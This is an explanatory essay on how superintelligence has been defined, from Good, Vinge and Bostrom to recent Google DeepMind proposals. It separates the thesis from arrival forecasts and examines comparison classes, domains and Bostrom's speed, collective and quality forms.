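# What "superintelligence" means, apart from when it might arrive

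## What a superintelligence claim says and what a date adds

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The word nearly always refers to an artificial system. The superintelligence thesis is the claim that machines could come to surpass people in this way, and it does not include a date. An arrival forecast adds a calendar date or a probability by each date, and public argument tends to focus on when a superintelligence might appear. A person can be right about the thesis and badly wrong about the date.

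*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, contains both a thesis and a forecast. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes both passages.

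The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had claimed only that one was more likely than not, so the outcome counts against his judgement without strictly refuting it, but the forecast failed as a guide to timing. His definition is unaffected because it doesn't include a date. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat remarks that discussions of artificial intelligence and its future rarely leave out the paragraph containing Good's definition.

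Good's dates had been shifting. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) referred back to an argument for a machine "within a few decades". In the 1962 chapter, he was more confident of some parts of his view than others. He wrote that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better machine, but he thought it only "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling below human genius. The year was a guess, and he wrote that his expectations might be wrong.

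### The working definition

The definition now in general use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its earliest form, in Bostrom (1997), required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, and counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". The version at the head of this section, which refers to cognitive performance, is from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The change in wording matters a little because an observer can check performance, while "smarter" suggests a quantity inside the head.

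A domain is a field of intellectual work that can be done well or badly, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses or negotiating a contract. Cognitive performance is how well someone or something does that work, judged by the result, such as the proof or the diagnosis. It does not depend on physical strength, what the thinker is made of, or whether it has any experiences. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) explicitly leaves the last two open, and allows for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

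He does exclude some things. A company or the scientific community can do what no single person can, but Bostrom denies that either is an intellect, and in many fields they do worse than one brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. (Which humans set the mark, and who decides what counts as a domain "of interest", the wording does not settle.)

Superintelligence differs from both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and narrow superhuman systems. AGI is AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, and older writers use "human-level AI" for much the same thing. A narrow superhuman system surpasses all humans in one domain or a few, like the strongest chess programs, which can do almost nothing besides play chess. A superintelligence would have the breadth of AGI and surpass humans across that whole range.

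### Six claims under one word

When people say that they believe in superintelligence, or that they don't, they may have any of these in mind:

1. A superintelligence would be such and such a thing (the definition).
2. Such a thing is possible.
3. People will build one.
4. It will arrive by a certain date.
5. It will follow human-level AI quickly, or slowly.
6. Once it exists, it will act in a certain way: obey, cure diseases, push humanity aside.

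Some of these do depend on others, but the dependence runs one way. Whoever says that people will build a superintelligence by 2040 has thereby said that people will build one, and that one is possible. Someone who says only that it is possible has said nothing about 2040. In terms of probability:

P(built by year Y) = P(possible) × P(ever built, if possible) × P(built by Y, if ever built)

Suppose one person puts these three factors at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and another puts them at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 (the figures are invented). Both forecasts come to about 22%. However, the first person expects superintelligence to be built eventually, while the second expects humanity to hold back and thinks superintelligence will come soon if humanity doesn't. A date alone doesn't show this difference. Someone can also be nearly certain of the thesis and still give a low probability for any given year.

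The claims about speed and behaviour describe what would happen if human-level AI, or something beyond it, existed, so a person can hold them without having an opinion on whether it ever will exist.

A sceptic can accept the definition and deny that any machine could meet it. Vinge names the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as authors of respected arguments against machine minds. Good's ceiling is another version: in his 1962 chapter he described machines that translate and write poetry at great speed, in a manner that gifted humans would find uninspired, and never get further. In comments of 2003 on his own essay, which appear in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, Vinge gave what he considered the strongest argument on this side. People might have all the hardware they need and still fail to organise it. He offered a half-joking law, that the best achievable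 effectiveness of software grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

E = k × log H

Each doubling of hardware, H, adds the same amount, k × log 2, to what the hardware can do, E. Exponential progress in chips would therefore yield only linear progress in what they can do. Taken alone, this is an argument about when superintelligence might arrive, because a logarithm has no upper limit and E eventually reaches any given level if hardware keeps doubling. The law counts against the possibility of superintelligence only if hardware also stalls. Vinge imagined that too, because engineers might be unable to automate the design work that further progress requires.

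Someone else may accept that superintelligence is possible but expect humanity to decide against building it. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on its development, which would be pointless unless superintelligence were possible and the ban had some chance of holding. Vinge rejected this position: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The Singularity is his name for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that he expects from it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Bostrom argued similarly from profit, military demand and the lack of any natural stopping point, but he allowed that strong political opposition might form once machines at or above human level were at issue.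 These arguments are about how firms and governments behave, and they don't follow from anything about what machines can do. Evidence of a working international ban would count against them but wouldn't affect whether superintelligence is possible.

One can also be sure that people will build superintelligence but decline to say when. Bostrom trusted Moore's law, the regular doubling of processor speed, for about fifteen years. Beyond that, he noted, a forecaster has to study what is physically feasible, and such studies show at best what will happen if people want it, but not when. Because the claim that superintelligence will be built does not include a date, a wrong date does not refute it. *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, another essay on Bostrom's site, argues that some wrong predictions in the past are not a good reason to conclude that artificial intelligence will never come. That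 seems right, but a long run of failed dates is decent evidence against the methods that produced them, and anyone who believed the claim only because of those methods should believe it less.

A date for superintelligence does not fix how quickly it follows human-level AI. A forecaster might name 2060 and have no idea whether human-level AI will come a month or thirty years earlier. Vinge came close to this in 2003. He kept his original range of years but did not commit himself, in those comments, to either a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours or a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. (He measured the transition up to superhuman control of events, which goes beyond superhuman ability.) A person can also have a view about the gap without giving a date. In a 1995 *Wired* passage collected by Elon University, Vinge said that "if we ever succeed" in making machines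 as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines that are smarter. Good thought the gap was small in money. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he supposed that if a machine of ordinary human ability could exist at all, an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost.

For behaviour, the best example is Good's own change of mind. His 1965 paper begins by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. It later adds that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. In a biographical note of 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over. In the note he reversed his expectation of the result, but he did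 not withdraw his definition or his claim that there would be an intelligence explosion. Vinge, in the *Wired* passage, in effect accepted a fast transition but called everything beyond it unknowable.

### Two papers that carried a thesis and a date

In the abstract of his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This prediction includes several of the six claims. The first part is a claim about what is possible, with a date attached. The second part combines a claim about speed with one about what the new intelligences would do. The prediction also covers more than thinking machines, since Vinge counted computer networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, and biologically improved brains.

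Vinge based the years on the hardware trend. He reported a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, apparently always well in the future. To avoid the same complaint, Vinge gave a range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still found that range reasonable, and 2030 has not yet passed.

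How little the range depends on the idea of superintelligence is clear from a workshop of August 1992 that Vinge describes. Most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, which means between 2002 and 2032. One minority put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, and that the shortfall might be ten orders. At one doubling every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion about fifty. So the minorities were some thirty-five years apart over a question about neurons, and had no need to disagree about what a superhuman intellect would be. (Vinge thought that in the ten-order case hardware progress might flatten out first, and the event never happen.)

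Bostrom's 1998 paper has the date in its title and the definition in its opening section. In the abstract, Bostrom promised "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of the coming century, or by about 2033. He started from the brain, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get an upper estimate of roughly 10^17 operations a second. For a lower estimate, he used the roboticist Hans Moravec's figure of 10^14, which Moravec had reached by comparing the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images, then scaling up to the whole brain.

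The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching the lower estimate of the brain's computing power would take about six doublings, and reaching the higher one sixteen or seventeen. Assuming a doubling every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom calculated that hardware would match the brain between 2004 and 2008 on the low estimate and between 2015 and 2024 on the high one. He expected the software to use the brain's principles of learning, and thought neuroscience would discover them within fifteen years, though he called this "a wild guess". He argued that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI because AIs would help build better AIs, processors would keep getting faster, and one machine could copy a skill that another had learned.

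Bostrom's later postscripts let a reader check the parts of his forecast separately. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing the forecast's low estimate, Moravec's, within the predicted window. Yet Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, so hardware turned out not to be the most important part of the forecast. In the same postscript he reported that a project to simulate neurons in much finer detail implied about 2 × 10^19 operations a second for a whole brain, two orders of magnitude above his old upper estimate. If that much detail were necessary, it would delay the hardware by seven to ten years at his doubling times.

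In March 2008 he revisited the abstract but did not change the definition. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that someone could make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, and said it was very uncertain whether and when it would happen.

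## Better than whom, at what and by how much

A definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans the machine must beat (the comparison class), at which kinds of work (the domains), by how much (the margin), and what time, tools and money each side may use (the resources). Two people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree over whether it is a superintelligence, because they have specified these differently.

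For example, the claim that a chess program "plays better than people" might mean that it beats a typical club player or the world champion. It might win 51 games in 100, or all of them. It might need a warehouse of computers and an hour for each move. The human opponent might also have the help of a computer.

### Four ways of filling in the form

Good's ultraintelligent machine must "far" surpass "any man however clever" in all of that man's intellectual activities. It must therefore beat the best poet at poetry and the best mathematician at mathematics, but the comparison is with one person at a time. The definition sets no condition on resources, though Good did consider the machine's monetary value. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and he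 reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, a value that would justify almost any price.

Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Fitch quoted to him in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, compares machines only with "humans", which is vaguer than the "best human brains" of his earlier versions. On the loosest reading, a machine could qualify by greatly exceeding the average adult at everything, even if it lost to a specialist in every field. The earlier versions make it unlikely that he meant this. Like Good's, his definition has no condition on resources.

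*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI", which rates performance and generality separately. A Level 1 system performs as well as an unskilled human or slightly better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, only people fluent in English count. A Level 5 system outperforms everyone. If it does so at one clearly defined task, it is narrow, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it does so across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, Morris and colleagues call it artificial superintelligence (ASI).

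The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is bigger than one percentile point suggests. If ten million people have some skill, a machine at the 99th percentile still loses to 100,000 of them, while a Level 5 machine beats them all. But the grid doesn't specify how much better a Level 5 machine must be. A machine that narrowly beat the best person in every field would count as an ASI for Morris and colleagues, but it wouldn't meet Bostrom's requirement to "greatly" exceed humans if he means the best humans.

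*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Google DeepMind, instead compares an ASI with a large group of experts. The ASI has to exceed what the group can do on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, and both sides have a time limit.

| Definition | Comparison class | Domains | Margin | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | No condition |
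| Bostrom's 2014 definition, as in Fitch | "Humans" (in 1998, the best human brains) | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | No condition |
| Level 5 general AI, Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | No time limit; use of tools an open question |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Reliably better | Humans: ten years, technology of 2010. Machine: a tenth of the time or less, no limit on computing |

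### Two hundred thousand years of expert work

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning it performs at the human median on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Level 2 of the older grid, but the match is loose because Level 2 refers to the median of skilled adults. For reading Latin, that is the median Latinist rather than the median adult, who can't read it at all. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are superhuman in many respects and lack only generality.

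ASI has to be a clear step above that. It is compared with a group of people because an AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether a contest with one person is a contest between individuals. The human score is the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or through its single best member.

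Their example is tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. They compare this group to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI reliably does better than the group, and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, or about 5,000 forty-year careers. The machine has to do better within one year. This is more demanding when people can divide up the work, as they can when designing an aircraft. If the problem instead requires a single difficult idea that would take one brilliant person ten years, and nobody could speed her up, the other 19,999 experts add little, and the machine only has to do better in one year than she would in ten.

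The comparison fixes technology at 2010 because people can do more with better tools and schooling, and some of those tools are AI systems. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans reach the level of an ASI on any task by first building an ASI and then handing it the task. Human ability would then include the machine's, so no machine could exceed it. Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the standard constant, provided that the group can't build a superintelligence within its ten years. Genewein and colleagues assume that it can't, which is fair, since nobody had built one by 2020. If the group did build one in year nine, it would match the machine on quality but still take longer.

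A drawback of fixing the year is that a machine could qualify as an ASI even if people with current tools could keep up with it. A team of biologists with the technology of 2010 has no AlphaFold, so a machine might easily meet the standard and still do no better than today's biologists with today's software.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which avoids the fixed year. Under this definition, a system is an ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. In chess, a program would meet a narrow version of the test once advice from grandmasters no longer improved its play. The humans could always set the machine aside and do the work themselves, so if adding them makes no difference, the machine alone must be at least as good as they are. They must also be unable to improve on its work, even with its help.

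They decided against this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people might go on improving the results of AI systems long after those systems had passed the 2010 bar. Second, it could mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking of their own to what a powerful ASI does, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. This second reason is more about the name than the test, and a plainer name would mostly solve the problem. The first reason is enough to explain the choice, since their subject is the path from AGI to ASI and a very distant endpoint would be less useful to them.

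The bar limits the machine's time but not its budget. The same paper estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls to a quarter or less of its previous level each year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A machine that beat the 20,000 experts would be an ASI whether it cost $1 billion or $1,000 a problem. At $1 billion it would work on a handful of problems that governments and large firms cared about, while at $1,000 it would work on almost anything.

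Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools, including ones that run on AI, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. This is a good rule for a buyer or a regulator, but it lets the human standard rise every year. A definition that has to mean the same thing in 2026 and 2040 needs something like Genewein and colleagues' fixed date.

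In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose giving humans and machines the same instructions and the same access to external tools. They would test an AI system together with any tools its makers have built in, which they admit is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They keep response speed separate from the abilities they measure because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Genewein and colleagues include speed in their definition of ASI.

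### Which humans

A common complaint about "human-level" AI is that there is no such level. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, reports surveys in which experts estimated when a machine could carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human", and notes that some researchers thought the notion of a human level ill-defined or misleading. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "performs at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because people differ by culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools. It adds that humans are not general problem-solvers, because their abilities fit the narrow range of tasks that their surroundings and culture require.

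This objection is serious for definitions of AGI but less so for definitions of superintelligence, at least those that use the best humans as the benchmark. A machine that beats everyone also beats the typical human, so nobody needs to find a representative person. The part of the objection about schooling and tools remains, because the best astronomer of today would be much harder to beat than the best astronomer of 1600. Genewein and colleagues' date roughly deals with that part.

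Testing whether a system beats the best people is harder than testing whether it beats a typical person. Burnell and colleagues propose a baseline of adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportions that match the population. They would report what percentage of these adults a system outperforms in each kind of ability. They warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to cover the full range of human ability. A random sample of 1,000 adults will almost certainly not include one of the world's leading mathematicians, so a machine that beat all 1,000 at mathematics might still be far worse than those mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the sample's top score in every kind of ability, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

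Testers who want to compare a machine with the best humans have to find those humans first. This is easy in chess, which has ratings and a world championship. But nobody knows who the world's best negotiator or judge of character is, so a claim that a machine far surpasses that person is partly a guess about how good that person is.

### "Virtually all" and "of interest"

Bostrom's definition needs the word "virtually" because performance in some domains has a ceiling. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. A definition that required a large margin in every domain would therefore rule out every possible machine. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem with a formal definition based on games, which requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a representative rational player in at least one game and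 to be outperformed in none. This is stricter than Bostrom's definition about breadth, since it allows no failures, but far more lenient about margin. A machine that was slightly better at one game and tied at all the others would meet both conditions.

Apart from the question of ceilings, it is unclear how many failures "virtually all" allows. Morris and colleagues declined to give a figure for their own levels. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that a figure would not help much, because a system that exceeds human performance in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

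The percentage also depends on how someone divides up the list. Suppose a machine surpasses everyone at mathematics but is hopeless at persuasion. If the list has sixty branches of mathematics and one entry for persuasion, the machine fails in fewer than 2% of domains. If mathematics is a single entry, it fails in half of them. (Adding up domains into one score runs into the same trouble, and a later section deals with it.)

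A missing ability should be judged by what depends on it. Being unable to judge wine has little effect on the rest of a machine's work, but a machine that can't learn new skills will fail in every field that appears after its training. Morris and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind when they asked whether some tasks, such as learning or knowing when to ask for help, should be compulsory. They also accepted that a system which passes most of a large and growing set of tests may still fail at something, but thought the remaining failures would eventually be too specialised to matter. On this reading, a machine can meet the "virtually all" standard despite isolated weaknesses, but not if it has a weakness that affects many fields.

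A machine can fall well short of "virtually all" and still be far above everyone in many fields. In the Morris grid, a machine that outperforms all humans in half of all fields and equals the median professional in the rest is rated Level 2, the same as one that equals the median professional in every field. The grid's designers knew that ratings hide such differences and recommended publishing the details. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, proposes several levels of generality as well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general.

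The words "of interest" leave open whose interest counts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that whoever claims superior performance usually also chooses the tasks, and can widen or narrow the list afterwards. A company could announce a superintelligence based on its own list of tasks, and a determined sceptic could add a new task each time a machine succeeded at the old ones. The paper notes that choosing one's own test does not make the result false. It also grants that if a system produces expert work across a wide span of paid occupations, there is something perverse about withholding the label over a further criterion.

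OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", so the market determines which tasks count, rather than the company. Morris and colleagues object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They would also include tasks that people value socially or artistically, and let testers keep adding more.

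A definition could also include tasks of no interest to humans. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences and distinguishes generality, which covers the tasks relevant to humans, from universality, which would cover any task that anything in the universe could practically tackle. Genewein and colleagues use a measure of this wider kind, universal intelligence, as their theoretical reference point, though they note that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". That restriction seems right for a claim about surpassing people. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and that it would by definition outperform all humans at these tasks because humans can't do them at all. But any ability at such tasks would be enough to surpass people, and a few such skills would not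 make up for a weakness in medicine or law.

There are three kinds of ability whose place on the list is in dispute.

Even researchers at the same company disagree about whether physical skill should count. Morris and colleagues don't require it, although they say that it makes a system more general and that a machine might need a body to learn some things about the world. By contrast, a test proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and count motor movements, alongside speech and text, under the faculty of producing outputs. A machine that planned operations better than any surgeon but couldn't control a scalpel could be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, but it would show a weakness on Burnell and colleagues' profile. The word "cognitive" in Bostrom's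 definition suggests that planning an operation counts and having a steady hand doesn't, but much of a surgeon's skill lies somewhere between the two.

Social skill is less controversial. Bostrom listed it in 1998, Morris and colleagues would test whether a system can work out what people think, and social cognition is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties. But social skill is hard to score. A nurse comforts a patient partly by being a fellow human, so a machine with better judgement about what to say might still comfort the patient less. The machine would then score lower on performance, though it isn't obvious that its cognition would be at fault.

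Taste and creativity are hard to measure because people have to judge them. Burnell and colleagues did not make creativity a separate faculty because a creative work has to be both new and good, and what counts as good is highly subjective and varies from field to field. They would instead measure abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing a wide variety of ideas. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* includes a third condition in its definition, that human experts in a game must not consider the machine's play below average. This works as a minimum, but less well for a claim that a machine is far above the best humans. A poem that greatly surpasses all human poetry has to do so in the opinion of human readers, who may be unable to tell or may prefer something else.

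Once the list is agreed, people can judge a particular machine against the definition, in the way that they judge a chess program by playing against it. A general test that works for every possible machine may not exist, because of a result in computability theory called Rice's theorem. It shows that if some programs have a given property of what programs compute and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. If "intelligent" were such a property, no general test for it could exist. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) uses a definition modelled on Good's, which counts a machine as intelligent if it can match any person in many or all kinds of intellectual work. Contrary to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding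 whether an arbitrary machine has a trait of this kind.

### A machine that loses to a university

Suppose a machine far surpasses every individual in every field but does worse than a good university. It proves better theorems than any mathematician and makes better diagnoses than any physician, but the university's several thousand researchers are better at working out the causes of a disease over ten years.

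This machine is ultraintelligent by Good's definition, which compares a machine with one man at a time. Morris and colleagues would also place it at Level 5. It meets Bostrom's 1998 definition, which refers to the best human brains, but his 2014 definition refers to "humans", which could mean individuals or groups. His remark that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences doesn't settle which he meant, because it concerns what can be a superintelligence rather than what one has to beat. The machine is not an ASI as Genewein and colleagues define the term, because it loses to a smaller group than the one they specify. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, would also exclude it, because it describes a superintelligence as able to perform feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can. The essay would class the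 machine as "full AGI", a system that does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can needs more than a comparison with individuals, because people design machines in groups. In 1998 Bostrom noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers. A machine that is better than each of those engineers is not necessarily better than all 400 working together.

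Four hundred copies of the machine would probably outdo the 400 engineers if they cooperated about as well as engineers do. Good's argument then works again, but only if the copies count as one machine or if it doesn't matter whether they do. Genewein and colleagues count them as one, since they allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances acting in the world in parallel.

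## Faster, more numerous or better in kind

Four hundred copies of a machine do as many hours of work in a day as one copy running four hundred times faster. A single machine running at human speed might still do better than either because it finds solutions that they miss. Any of these could greatly outperform the best engineers, and the definition of superintelligence does not distinguish between them. Bostrom does so in the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he calls them collective, speed and quality superintelligence.

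### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. It could lack some human abilities, such as dancing a mazurka, and still qualify, because he is interested in abilities with economic or strategic importance. His simplest example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a whole human brain, running on fast hardware.

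An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person would have about 2.7 years of its own time in each calendar day. At 10,000 times human speed, it would have about 27 years. How much work it could do in that time depends on whether it rests. A person who works eight hours a day, five days a week and fifty weeks a year works 2,000 hours a year. An emulation that kept the same hours would do 2.7 or 27 years of work per calendar day, depending on its speed. One that never stopped would work 24,000 hours per calendar day at the lower speed, equal to 12 years of human work, and 240,000 hours at the higher speed, equal to 120 years.

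The forum post *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* uses rough headcounts and the same working hours to estimate that Google DeepMind does a year and a half of work in a day, and all AI researchers together do nearly 200 years. These figures seem to treat a year as 8,760 hours, and on that scale the emulation that never stops does 27 years of work a day. One emulation would therefore match about eighteen Google DeepMinds in hours worked, but only about a seventh of the whole field.

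An emulation that is just like a human mind may not be able to use all this time. Bostrom doubts that such a mind could live through thousands of subjective years without going mad or falling into a rut. If its memory has a fixed size, it must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns. Its owners could restart it from an earlier copy, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

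A faster mind doesn't speed up events outside it. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup would seem to take 75 minutes to fall one metre. Bostrom's figure of several hours is somewhat high. Even at the speed of light, a message to the far side of the world and back takes 0.13 seconds, or about 22 minutes of the fast mind's time. Bostrom therefore expects that very fast minds working together would move into the same building.

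An experiment that takes a year still takes a year, and at this speed the mind waits 10,000 subjective years for the result. Suppose a project takes people ten years, of which eight go on thinking and two on waiting for experiments. The fast mind does the thinking in about seven hours, but the project still takes two years. If a share f of a project is thinking, and the mind thinks s times faster than people do, then:

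overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up 80% of a project's time, speeding up the thinking alone can never make the project more than five times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. A fast mind might also shorten that 20% by getting more out of old data, running experiments side by side or replacing some of them with simulations. But a simulation is only as good as the theory behind it, so it can't replace an experiment meant to test that theory.

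Genewein and colleagues set a standard under which a machine must do in one year or less what experts do in ten. No machine can meet it on a task that involves two years of unavoidable waiting. A machine can therefore meet the standard on "virtually all" tasks only if few tasks involve such long waits, and many tasks in medicine or ecology do.

### Numbers

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its overall performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. Weaker versions already exist, such as firms, research fields and countries. According to Bostrom, these do best on problems whose parts people can solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain.

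Bostrom sets a high threshold for collective superintelligence. Neither a 50% rise in world population nor a better format for academic conferences would meet it. The threshold is also relative to humanity's collective abilities in the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so by Pleistocene standards humanity may already be close to a collective superintelligence.

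Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times as many people. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion inhabitants include 700,000 of them. In 1998 Bostrom had denied that the scientific community is an intellect. In the book he still distinguishes a loose collective from a unified mind, but he counts MegaEarth's whole civilisation as a superintelligence, which broadens his earlier definition.

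How much the extra geniuses would add is debatable, and commenters argued about it at length in response to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book. One of them, PhilGoetz, had counted the significant advances in four published lists. By his count, advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while he guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much. He concluded that total output hardly depends on the number of scientists, because the scientific community can't absorb most of what they produce.

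Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, while publishable ones a few years later were "insanely hard". PhilGoetz's method is also flawed because a list of significant advances tends to include only the few most impressive items from each period, so it will show falling output per scientist even if the total keeps growing. He had not published the analysis, and his conclusion implies that science would progress as fast with the workforce of 1700 as it does now, which is hard to believe. Still, both sides expect MegaEarth to produce far less than a million times as much science.

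Collectives are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop assistant who tries to stop someone from stealing chewing gum. The assistant reacts no faster than anyone else would. The company may have hired and trained that assistant much more cleverly than one person would have, but that thinking took months or years.

### Quality

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the idea is unclear, since nobody has met a mind smarter than the smartest humans, and he explains it with two comparisons.

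Bostrom explains quality superintelligence partly by comparing people with other animals. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, but none of these animals does science. Chimpanzees don't learn to talk as people do, even with intensive training. So speed and numbers don't fully explain the human advantage, and some of it must come from how human brains are organised. Bostrom also points to small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have many of the distinctive human abilities without a large society. He concedes in a note that this evidence is imperfect, because a much larger population may have developed the band's language and tools.

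Bostrom's other comparison is with people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other respects, which suggests the ability depends on specialised circuits rather than general brainpower. If some people lack a talent that others have, there may be talents that every human lacks. A mind with one of these might need no more computing power than a human brain. Bostrom thinks people would become superintelligent if they gained a new ability as useful as language.

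### Whether one form can replace another

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. He therefore says that all three have the same "indirect reach", meaning what a system can achieve by first building something else. By this reasoning, humanity also has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build a superintelligence, so we learn little from it about what each form can do by itself. He thinks there may be no definite ranking of those direct abilities. Speed suits long chains of sequential steps, numbers suit work that can be divided, and quality is, "in some vague sense", the most capable.

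*Superintelligence 5* suggests that speed can largely replace numbers. A fast mind can do a hundred people's jobs in turn without holding meetings, but a hundred people can't speed up steps that must be done in order. A group has more varied knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

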